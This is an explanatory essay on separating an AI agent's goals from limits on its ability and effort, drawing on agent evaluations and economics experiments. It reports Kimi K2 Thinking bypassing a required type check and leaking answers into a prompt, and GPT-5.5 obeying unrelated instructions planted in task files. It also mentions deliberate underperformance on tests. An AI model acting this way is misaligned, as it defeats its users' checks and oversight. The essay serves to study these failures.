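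The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They tested each model on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds. The strongest models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now far behind the frontier. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. Thirty runs is a small sample for this kind of score. With 30 orders, the purchasing agent's score of 0.22 would have a standard error of about 0.20, compared with about 0.03 for 1,000 orders.

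Most models were not fully goal-directed on at least some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't, and built worse towers than it could have.

Fewer measurements aren't always a sign of slacking. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once, set aside the two that looked short, and measured the other two three more times each. It averaged only 2.5 measurements per block and built the tallest possible tower. A model that has to report one block's exact height can't save effort this way. Tower height is better evidence than the number of measurements, and most models built worse towers than their measured skills allowed.

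Long conversations can also make language models less accurate, which could explain the drop without any lack of pursuit. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation, making the text at least as long as in the full task. The models generally still did better than on the full task, so length does not fully explain the drop. However, the check covered only the Gemini models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did get worse in some long conversations.

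In Plan and Execute, models' scores differed from their performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built towers about as well within the larger task as when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly when that was the only task but did no better than the other models on the full task.

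On Information Gathering, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, most clearly with five blocks. According to the paper, encouragement still left the model far short of what its skills allowed. But the model's average score on that task was close enough to 1 that the researchers couldn't be sure it fell short at all, so the remaining gap was probably small.

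Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others. They also tended to keep rebuilding a 15-block tower after it fell, although the Gemini models were an exception. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a trait of the model and not only of the task. The evidence covers eight models in one toy environment, and the paper calls for tests on hundreds of tasks in many domains.

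*GDM paper*, a forum commentary on this work, objects that the measure is nearly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scoring above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. That seems right for these tasks. A score near the maximum can't show whether later models are more goal-directed, so researchers need tasks on which current models don't use their full ability.

### Unused ability in newer models

A simple way to create such tasks is to ask for several things at once. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several in one prompt. On the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond, Claude Opus 5, run with medium reasoning effort, lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy when it had to answer ten at a time. Smaller open models lost considerably more. Accuracy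 did not fall on questions that needed little reasoning.

The models reasoned less about each question even though they had room for more, since most responses used less than a quarter of the text the model could handle. With $k$ questions in the prompt, the reasoning per question was roughly proportional to $k^m$, where the median value of $m$ across models and datasets was −0.54. A question in a group of ten therefore gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Easy and hard questions lost about the same fraction. This left enough reasoning for short problems, but the models often failed problems that took long reasoning when asked alone.

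Li and colleagues attribute this to an implicit budget that the models allocate badly. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, this would count as incomplete goal-directedness, because the models demonstrably have the ability and don't use it. But deciding how much thought a problem needs is also an ability, and the models may be poor at it. Either way, if the purchasing software sends orders to the agent in batches of ten, the company should also test ranking in batches of ten. If accuracy drops, smaller batches may help more than encouragement. In the study, grouping questions by how much batching hurt performance on them preserved accuracy and used fewer tokens than asking each one separately.

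A model can have two skills and still lack the ability to combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested pairs of trained skills, such as operations on digits and edits to records. Models succeeded at least 88% of the time when they applied the skills in two separate calls, but less than 8% of the time when they had to apply both in one call. Digit skills did combine well with operations that the models had seen in training, with a median accuracy of 100%. Low motivation seems an unlikely explanation for the failures in single calls. An investigator who had tested the skills only separately would have predicted near-perfect performance on the combined task and then wrongly concluded that the models weren't trying.

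### When the score misleads

The score of 0.22 therefore depends on how the company's agent gets from ranking suppliers to placing an order. Everitt and colleagues found from their logs that the models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together. On three of the four tasks, however, the researchers had to add a hint that a model's first arrangement might not be the best. Their check on conversation length has a related weakness. Leading a model through the parts keeps the text long but also gives the model a plan, so the improvement could come from help organizing the work.

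The company can test this step by giving the agent its own ranking, with A at the top, and asking it to place the order. If it now buys from A, it may earlier have failed to organize the steps or not bothered to rank the suppliers. If it still buys from C, neither of these can explain its choice.

The method also assumes that short tests need less motivation than long tasks. If an agent puts little effort into the test as well, the test understates its ability and the score is too high. Suppose the purchasing agent skims the price list during the ranking test and puts A first only 70% of the time and C first otherwise. Its attainable saving would appear to be 8.8, and its score would rise from 0.22 to about 0.79, even though its purchases hadn't changed. An agent may also deliberately underperform on a test, so measured ability is only a lower bound on true ability.

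The simulated return could also be lower than the agent's actual return, because a larger task sometimes gives an agent more time to notice and fix an earlier mistake, or may hold its attention better. The method needs tasks that divide cleanly into parts, with a known rule for predicting the whole from the parts. Buying from a price list meets this condition fairly well, but negotiating a contract probably doesn't.

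Even an accurate score does not identify what the agent was doing instead. These three records all have an average saving of 8.7 and a score of 0.22:

| Orders for A | Orders for B | Orders for C | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 300 | A pull toward C |
| 477 | 264 | 259 | Full effort on some orders and random choice on the rest |
| 0 | 900 | 100 | Avoidance of A |

Everitt and colleagues assessed only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model that stopped measuring early could therefore have been pursuing that trained goal competently, or following a rule to stop once an answer seemed good enough.

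### Deviations that take skill

Sometimes the deviation is evidence of ability, because incompetence usually produces failures that achieve nothing in particular. An agent that finds C's page after the supplier list moves, fills in the crate quantities correctly and splits each order to stay below the approval limit is clearly not confused about purchasing in general.

Researchers first drew this contrast in simple game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earns a reward by avoiding obstacles and reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps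 its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They would have counted it as a failure of ability if the agent had died or got stuck. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

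To make "acting toward a goal" precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through a level. In one, the agent is optimizing some reward $R$. In the other, it is a "device" $d$ that follows a fixed rule without optimizing anything. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

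Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. A common choice makes $p(\tau \mid R)$ proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, the same exponential form as in the Boltzmann model. The result depends on the weights $\eta$, so investigators who start with different views about which goals are plausible could reach different conclusions about the same path.

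Skill in one area doesn't prove skill in another. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might not recognize it anywhere else. Its failure would then be partly one of ability, even if it ran well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) addresses this by requiring that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. For the purchasing agent, the company would have to show, as the ranking test does, that the agent can identify A as the cheapest supplier, however skillfully it handles its orders for C.

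The distinction also affects whether a better model will help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions should reduce its incompetent errors, but if it is planning toward the wrong goal, they will help it achieve that goal. Upgrading the purchasing model could eliminate orders caused by misread crate prices, but it could also make an agent that favored C better at hiding that preference.

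### Checking whether the agent knew the better action

The ranking test shows that the agent can usually identify the best supplier, but not whether it did so on a particular order. The agent's written reasoning may help show that. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) studied the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model works out the right action and then takes another. The models had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, using a standard rule that gives extra credit to options they have rarely tried. The researchers checked separately whether the model's written calculations pointed to the right option and whether the model chose it. The company could likewise compare the supplier that the agent's reasoning calls cheapest with the one it buys from.

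A model can fail to act on what it knows without having a competing goal. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), models had to judge whether a task required an external tool and then call it. With one version of Alibaba's Qwen3, cases in which the model knew it needed the tool but didn't call it exceeded the opposite cases by 42.58 percentage points. With the reasoning version of the same model, the difference was 1.96 points. If the model had been avoiding the tools for a settled reason, time to think would probably not have reduced the difference so much.

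Researchers can also look inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, could move through grids to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as expected if its ability was limited. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

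The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and, on average, placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map, ranging from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in nearly open grids. These moves look like sensible steps by an agent with an imprecise representation of its position.

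This is suggestive, but the 57.9% probably overstates how many errors came from a faulty map. In open areas, two of the four directions are often equally good, so even a badly wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The model's moves also generally matched the best moves on the true grid more often than the best moves on the reconstructed grid, which suggests the probe lost information the model had. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, more of its moves fit the maps, but extra positions also make it easier for any move to count as right.

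A probe can show that a model holds information without showing that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues edited a model's activations to try to change where it or its goal appeared on its internal map. The model changed its moves only when they edited all the layers at once, at particular points in the text, so the causal link between the map and the moves remains unproven. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a related problem. Researchers could still read a relevant hidden quantity from the layers where a model was forming its action, but the model didn't make full use of it in that action. If a probe found "A is cheapest" inside the purchasing agent as it bought from C, that would be evidence that the agent hadn't misread the price, but it wouldn't prove that the agent preferred C.

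In the grid study, Arghal and colleagues also found a deviation that a faulty map doesn't obviously explain. In some grids, they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. They suggest that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. This tendency affects behavior much as a weak goal would, but a learned association is enough to explain it.

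### Capable agents that do more than the task

An agent can also use its abilities fully on the assigned task and still depart from it by doing extra things. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No More, No Less* with 89 command-line tasks. They moved a necessary piece of information from each request to somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a comment in a file, and placed an unrelated instruction next to it. In one example, the agent had to recover records from a damaged database, and the note with the missing information also told it to save the operating system's version number to a file.

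The scoring separates ability from pursuit much as goal-directedness does. Cue utilization, $U$, is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task after seeing the missing information, counting only tasks it can solve when given a complete request. Distraction resistance, $R$, is the share of runs in which it sees the unrelated instruction and doesn't follow it. The study calls their product, $T = U \times R$, task alignment.

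| Agent | Original tasks solved | $U$ | $R$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

Mavali and colleagues conclude that capability and task alignment are only weakly linked. Across all ten agents they tested, the correlation between tasks solved and $T$ is about 0.34. Without Claude Opus 4.7, it falls to about −0.30, so the data don't reliably show that more capable agents stay closer to the task. Newer models have since replaced the two strongest agents, but GPT-5.5's result is a clear example of high ability with poor restraint.

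Most of these additional actions don't look like the pursuit of a private goal. In the database example, GPT-5.5 described saving the version number as something the task required, while Claude Opus 4.7 declined because the instruction hadn't come from the user. The two open models studied more closely followed unrelated instructions more often when the instructions resembled the task or appeared next to useful information. An agent that misjudges which instructions count would behave this way. If C's price list included a note asking buyers to place a monthly order, the purchasing agent might obey it for the same reason, even though it could rank the suppliers perfectly.

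Hiding such notes from the agent is difficult. One filter cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini followed unrelated instructions from 65% to 3%, but it also removed information the agent needed, so the share of tasks completed fell from 36% to 1%.

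## Satisficing and limited effort

An agent that can identify the cheapest supplier may still stop looking once it finds an acceptable one. The economist Herbert Simon described this behavior in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and soon afterwards named it satisficing. He objected that standard theory credits people with far more information and computing power than they have. In his alternative, a person sets an aspiration level, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. One of his examples is a homeowner who sets an acceptance price each day and sells if an offer exceeds it.

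If the options arrive in the order $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the threshold is $\tau$, a satisficer takes option $a_k$, where

$$k = \min\{\, i : u(a_i) \ge \tau \,\}.$$

Simon let the threshold move as well. It rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

An optimal searcher may also stop before it has seen everything, but it works out its threshold from the cost of looking. Suppose it holds an offer worth $z$, another look costs $c$, and the next offer is worth an unknown amount $X$. The look will improve its position by $E[\max(X - z, 0)]$ on average, so it should stop once that falls to $c$. Its threshold $z^*$ therefore solves

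$$E[\max(X - z^*, 0)] = c.$$

Suppose the purchasing agent expects the next supplier to save the company $10,000, $9,000 or $6,000 with equal chance. If it already holds C's offer, which saves $6,000, reading another offer would save an average of ($4,000 + $3,000 + $0)/3 ≈ $2,333 more. Stopping there makes sense only if reading another offer costs more than that, and reading one more line of a price list costs a fraction of a cent. An agent that counted only the company's costs would read all three offers.

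Both rules take the first offer above a threshold, so one batch of orders can't distinguish them, but changing the stakes can. A threshold of 8 is optimal if each look costs $1,000. If the company's orders grew so that every saving was ten times larger, an optimal searcher would raise its threshold from 8 to 97 and accept only A. A satisficer that kept its threshold at 8 would start accepting C, which would now save 60.

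### Signatures of a threshold

With a threshold of 6, the purchasing agent takes whichever supplier the software lists first. A threshold of 8 excludes C, and the agent takes A or B, whichever comes first. If the company shuffles the list on each of 1,000 orders, the expected results are:

| Threshold | A | B | C | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 333 | 333 | 333 | 8.33 |
| 8 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 9.5 |
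| 9.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first row looks exactly like random choice and would score zero for goal-directedness, although anyone who knew the list order could predict every purchase.

If the list is shuffled, no mixture of thresholds can give C more orders than B, because B clears every threshold that C clears and each comes before the other equally often. So if the company shuffled the list and C still got 300 orders to B's 100, the agent was not simply satisficing on the true savings. If the company didn't shuffle the list, and A came first on 600 orders, B on 100 and C on 300, a threshold of 6 would reproduce the record exactly.

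Behavior should also change abruptly at the threshold. When C comes first and the threshold is 6, the agent always buys from C at a saving of 6 and never at 5.9. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1.79, the same drop in the saving would lower the odds of choosing C over A by only 16%.

Lowering C's saving below the threshold therefore separates satisficing from plain position bias, but it doesn't show whether an agent has position bias or just reads the first offer and stops, whatever that offer is. Raising A's saving helps distinguish those two. The table below gives C's share of orders when C comes first, for a satisficer with a threshold of 6, for an agent that reads only the first offer, and for an agent that compares all three but treats the first as worth 5 more than it is (with β = 1.79).

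| Change to the offers | Threshold of 6 | Reads one offer | Compares, but favors first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| C's saving falls to 5 | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| A's saving rises to 20 | 100% | 100% | almost 0% |

The company doesn't know the threshold in advance, so it would have to lower C's saving in several steps. An agent that reads every offer and then picks the top slot regardless would produce the same orders as one that reads only the first offer. If each offer has its own page, the company could tell these two agents apart by logging which pages are opened.

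A real threshold might vary from run to run. If it follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) centered on $m$ with spread $s$, the chance that C clears it is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(C) - m)/s}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between C and an option worth $m$, with β = 1/s, so the sharp edge can blur into the same curve that noisy comparison produces. The blurred satisficer would still ignore A's saving whenever C came first and cleared the threshold, so testing for that is more reliable than looking for a sharp edge.

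### Observing the search

We can learn little about how people search from their final choices alone. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) addressed this problem by recording people's provisional choices. Each option was a sum written out in words and was worth its total in dollars. Participants could select an option at any time and switch as often as they liked. The researchers paid them for whichever option they had selected at a random moment, so they had a reason to switch whenever they found a better one.

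Many participants behaved as Simon had described. They worked through the options, switched when they found a better one and stopped once they had something good enough, often missing the best option. Their thresholds for "good enough" fell when the sums were harder, as optimal search predicts. But the thresholds also rose when there were more options, which departs from optimal search if each look takes the same effort, because the optimal threshold then doesn't depend on how many options remain.

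If the agent is a language model, an investigator can instead interrupt its reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* measures effort by how early a model's reasoning is enough to earn the reward. The method is meant to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in the scoring instead of solving the task, and it relies on the loophole being easier. The company could cut off the purchasing agent's reasoning after each supplier and make it order immediately. A satisficer's choice would stop changing at the first acceptable offer, while an agent that compared every offer would switch to A when it got there.

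Interrupting the agent is probably safer than asking it to report its provisional choices, because reporting could change its behavior. In a task described in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would improve a weaker model's general mathematics. It often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped doing this when the software made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so.

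### Costly information and softmax choice

So far an agent has paid a cost for each option and learned its exact value. It might instead pay for precision, glancing at every offer and studying none of them. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what an optimal agent does when it can learn anything it likes about its options but pays λ for each unit of information. The quantity of information is how strongly its choices depend on the actual payoffs:

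$$I = E\Big[\sum_a P(a \mid u) \ln \frac{P(a \mid u)}{\bar P(a)}\Big].$$

Here $P(a \mid u)$ is the chance of choosing $a$ when the payoffs are $u$, and $\bar P(a)$ is the average of that chance over all the situations the agent expects. An agent that ignores the payoffs has $I = 0$. Maximizing the average payoff minus $\lambda I$, with a multiplier $\mu(u)$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, requires

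$$u(a) - \lambda \ln \frac{P(a \mid u)}{\bar P(a)} - \mu(u) = 0,$$

which rearranges to

$$P(a \mid u) = \frac{\bar P(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \bar P(b)\, e^{u(b)/\lambda}}.$$

If the options look alike before the agent studies them, the $\bar P$ terms are equal and cancel, which leaves the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. A low β can therefore describe an agent that misjudges payoffs however hard it tries, or one that could judge them well but finds that doing so takes too much effort, and we can't tell which from the shape of the curve.

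Changing the agent's expectations might distinguish limited effort from random errors in perception. Suppose the company truthfully tells the agent that A will be cheapest on nearly all of next month's orders. If gathering information takes effort, the agent should raise $\bar P(A)$ and choose A more often, even on an order whose offers are the same as before. Errors that come from independent shocks to perception, as in the standard Boltzmann model, would stay the same. The formula also handles duplicate listings better than the Boltzmann model. If the agent knows that two listings are copies of A's offer, they share A's weight, and the total weight on A does not change.

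However, information costs are a poor explanation for the tilt toward C. If A and B have equal weights, fitting the record of 600, 100 and 300 requires $\bar P(C)$ to be 648 times as large as $\bar P(A)$. The agent would have to expect to buy from C almost every time. And if it knew the three offers never changed, it would have nothing to learn and would always choose A.

Habit can also lead to a similar formula. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), an agent uses a low-effort automatic process by default and deliberates only some of the time. The automatic process chooses each option with probability proportional to a weight, which is larger for more salient or familiar options because they take less effort to choose. A brand that appeared often in a model's training text could get more orders this way, even if choosing it saved the company nothing.

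### Inferring a budget along with the goal

The Boltzmann model doesn't account for how hard a good action is to find. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) give the example of an agent in a maze with an orange star and a blue star. When both are easy to reach, the agent goes to the orange one. When the path to the orange star is harder to find, it goes to the blue one. The payoffs and the length of the best route haven't changed, so the Boltzmann model can't explain the switch. An observer who relied on the model might conclude that the agent's preferences had changed.

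Their alternative treats the amount of computation as a second unknown. The observer assumes that the agent runs some search procedure for $k$ steps and then acts on what it has found. Each agent has its own distribution of budgets, $p(k \mid \eta)$, and the observer looks for the rewards $R$ and budget parameters $\eta$ that best explain the actions, where

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_k p(k \mid \eta)\, \pi(a \mid s; R, k).$$

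Here $s$ is the situation, and $\pi(a \mid s; R, k)$ is the chance that a search of $k$ steps leads to action $a$. Jacob and colleagues use search procedures that can stop at any time and still give an answer, so they don't need to run a separate search for each budget $k$. A 20-step search produces the results of the 1-step to 19-step searches along the way, so testing all 20 budgets takes about as long as testing the largest.

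Jacob and colleagues simulated five agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. Their method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model's fitted β was nearly the same for the agents that looked 1 and 20 moves ahead. This test favored the method because the simulated agents used exactly the search procedure it assumed. On data from people playing chess and describing colors to a partner, the method matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets correlated with the players' skill.

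The purchasing agent's budget could be the number of supplier pages it opens before buying the best offer it has seen. On a shuffled list, an agent that opens one page sends a third of its orders to each supplier. An agent that opens two sends two-thirds to A, a third to B and none to C. No mixture of budgets gives C more orders than B, so this model, like satisficing, cannot explain a shuffled record in which C is ahead. The record would be harder to interpret if the list had not been shuffled.

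Many language models have a setting for how much to reason, so the budget can be varied directly. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) did this with 285 prompts about physical consequences, running each prompt four times per setting. At low effort, the models often put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the outcomes. More effort reduced this tendency in several models, but not consistently across all of them. More reasoning can sharpen a comparison, but it can also produce more arguments for the original leaning. If C's orders disappeared at a higher effort setting, limited effort would be a good explanation for them, but the company would learn little if they remained.

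### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* sketches an investigation of an agent that appeared to be avoiding work. The agent, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to make a small improvement to a software library by adding a type checker, which finds places where code may receive the wrong kind of data. It had to set the checker to run before every commit (a saved change to the project). It also had to add and commit a small marker file.

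The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could fix them all or commit without fixing them, which the instructions ruled out. It used a workaround in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and claims that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The investigators first asked whether the model was avoiding the work or had misunderstood the task. If it was avoiding work, it should have used workarounds less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors. If it sincerely thought that the errors should stay, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

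The smooth fall is good evidence that the amount of work mattered, but a longer list of errors is also harder to get through. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) found that coding agents solved 54.9% of tasks in which they ran into three to five errors, and only 22.6% of those with more than 20. The comparison is loose, because those errors came up during the work and difficult tasks probably produce more of them. Still, a model that expected to fail at a long repair might look for a way around it. Comparing many trivial errors with a few difficult ones would help separate effort from ability, since the trivial ones would take more work but less skill. The fall also suggests that the model had no fixed limit on effort, because a limit would have made the rate drop suddenly at some number of errors.

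The third-person result shows that the model could recognize the right course of action, but not that it did so during the run. A model may recognize a rule in general and still justify an exception in its own case. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?*, a LessWrong post about the same research, gives an example from the number-guessing task. Kimi K2 Thinking reportedly called reading the secret file legitimate 80% of the time when asked partway through its own run, and never when asked in the third person.

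The investigators then looked for signs that the model knew the user would object. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. A model with something to hide should have picked the narrow review more often after cheating than after fixing the errors honestly, but this never happened. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warns that this could easily be wrong. The model may have suspected a test or found the review options confusing. It may also have known that the user would object but been unwilling to cover up the workaround.

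Kimi seems to have lowered its aspiration level when success proved difficult. This isn't quite satisficing in Simon's sense, because the workaround didn't meet the standard the user had set. Simon's homeowner is free to lower the asking price, but Kimi had no authority to change the user's standard.

### Whether saving effort is a goal

A preference for less work can look like loyalty to a supplier. Suppose that ordering from A or B takes ten steps and ordering from C takes one. If the agent values each step it avoids at $\kappa$, C gets a bonus of $9\kappa$ over the others. Fitting the record of 600, 100 and 300 at β = 1.79 requires a bonus of about 3.6, so $\kappa$ is roughly $400 per step. This explains why the agent chose C more often than B even on a shuffled list, without assuming that it cares about C.

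That dislike of extra steps can be read as a limit, since every decision-maker has finite time and attention. An agent may use them sparingly without wanting anything different from what the company wants. If the extra steps took no time or attention, the deviation would disappear. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) treats doing the "minimum sufficient version of a task" as low productiveness, one side of a personality trait, and explicitly separates it from dishonesty and defiance.

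Limited effort can also be read as a goal. *Model Incrimination* attributes Kimi's shortcuts to a "legitimate disposition towards less effortful courses of action". If that disposition predicts shortcuts in new tasks, it counts as a goal in the same modest sense as a preference for C. To satisfy it, the agent also gives up something the user asked for, much as an agent that favored C would give up savings.

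Let $S(e)$ be the score that effort $e$ brings, with each extra unit of effort adding less than the one before. An agent with a limit maximizes $S(e)$ subject to $e \le K$, while an agent that dislikes effort maximizes $S(e) - \kappa e$. We can't tell them apart in a single situation, because an agent with a binding limit $K$ makes the same choice as one with $\kappa = S'(K)$. If the score becomes more valuable, the agent that dislikes effort will work harder, but the limited agent can't because it is already at its limit.

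This test could easily mislead. Foster's language models hardly responded to prizes 100 times larger, so an agent that didn't work harder might have reached its limit or might just be indifferent to the stakes. Unused capacity is more informative. When Li and colleagues gave models several questions at once, the models cut their reasoning short with plenty of room left. They could have been saving effort, or following a habit from training that involves no trade-off.

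An agent that did extra work now to avoid more work later would be a stronger sign of a goal. The company could test for this by offering the agent a way to permanently disable a tedious check, where disabling it takes more steps today than running it. An agent that planned to reduce its total work would have a reason to accept, while one that only avoids effort on its current task would decline. Nothing in the Kimi case shows this kind of planning, and the shortcuts there seem closer to a preference for less effort on the current task.

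The easier experiment for the purchasing company is to make all three order forms the same length. If the agent has been saving effort, for whatever reason, it should stop placing extra orders with C. If it wants C to have the business, it should keep favoring C, even if the company makes C's form the longest.

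## How economists separated motives from mistakes in experiments

Making the order forms the same length removes one possible attraction of C without changing the rest of the task. Experimental economists have long used comparisons like this to study why people in the public goods game continue to give money away even though the rules reward them for keeping it.

In Andreoni's (1995) version, from *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, five players each receive 60 tokens. Each token a player keeps earns that player 1 cent. Each token put into a common pot earns all five players half a cent each. Giving a token therefore costs the giver half a cent and earns the other four players 2 cents in total.

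| Who gives all 60 tokens | A giver earns | A player who gives nothing earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 60 cents |
| One player | 30 cents | 90 cents |
| Four players | 120 cents | 180 cents |
| Everyone | 150 cents | |

A player earns 30 cents more by keeping everything, whatever the others do, so the incentive is to give nothing. Andreoni's players gave 56% of their tokens in the first of ten rounds and still gave 26.5% in the last.

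Players who gave tokens away may have been kind, or they may not have understood the game. The average gift doesn't show which, because nobody can give less than nothing, so every mistake looks like generosity. A player who picked at random how many tokens to give would give away half on average. The purchasing agent's errors also all go in one direction.

### Paying players by rank

Andreoni solved this by changing how players were paid without changing their best move. In one condition, a player's cash depended on how their game earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Players could still come first by giving nothing. But the total cash was now fixed, so cooperating could no longer make the group richer and only lowered a player's own rank.

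Seeing the ranks might have changed behavior even without the new payments, by making the incentives clearer or the players more competitive. Students in a third condition therefore saw their ranks but collected their ordinary game earnings. Each condition had 40 students, and the experimenters regrouped them at random every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

| Condition | Share of tokens given | Share of decisions to give something |
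|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44.1% | 72.3% |
| Ranks shown, ordinary pay | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Ranks shown, pay by rank | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni attributed the giving that remained when subjects were paid by rank to confusion. He attributed the difference in giving between that condition and the one that only showed subjects their ranks to kindness. The drop in giving caused by showing the ranks could reflect either confusion or kindness. Averaged over the rounds, confusion accounted for 33% of the decisions to give, kindness for 43%, and 23% remained ambiguous, so kindness's total share was between 43% and 67%. Confusion explained 81% of these decisions in the first round and 14% in the last.

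Andreoni summarized his results as about half kindness and half confusion, but that split is by number of decisions. If we divide up the tokens instead, the ambiguous share grows to 48%, and kindness could account for anywhere from 23% to 72%. The method also counted at least one player's deliberate giving as confusion. This player, who was paid by rank, kept everything for the first half of the game, then gave everything away to "give others a chance".

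### Replacing the other players with computers

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) used a control designed for direct comparison with the ordinary game. One person played in a group with three computer players and was told that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance. Before each decision, the person also learned how much the computers would contribute that round, so contributing could not help another person or encourage anyone to contribute in return.

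People with computer partners still gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% for people in groups of four humans. Houser and Kurzban therefore attributed 54% of the giving in the ordinary game to confusion. Their estimate roughly agrees with Andreoni's, although it comes from only 20 people in the human groups and 32 with computers.

Andreoni disagrees with Houser and Kurzban about why giving declines over the rounds. He suspected that kind players gave up after others failed to reciprocate. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, giving fell from 46% to 14% when participants played with computers, but only from 62% to 51% when they played with people, so falling confusion could explain the whole decline among those playing with people. But that decline was unusually small, and Houser and Kurzban kept the same groups together for all ten rounds, whereas Andreoni changed his every round.

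Later experiments also found that learning matters, but they differed on how much. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in a comment on Houser and Kurzban's paper, withheld the information players needed to understand the game, so players could learn only by trial and error. This learning explained 41% of the change in contributions in an ordinary game, which Bayer and colleagues treat as a lower bound. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separately controlled whether players saw their own payoffs and others' contributions. Contributions fell most when players saw their own payoffs, whether or not they also saw what others gave. This favors learning over disappointment at others' low contributions as the main cause of the decline.

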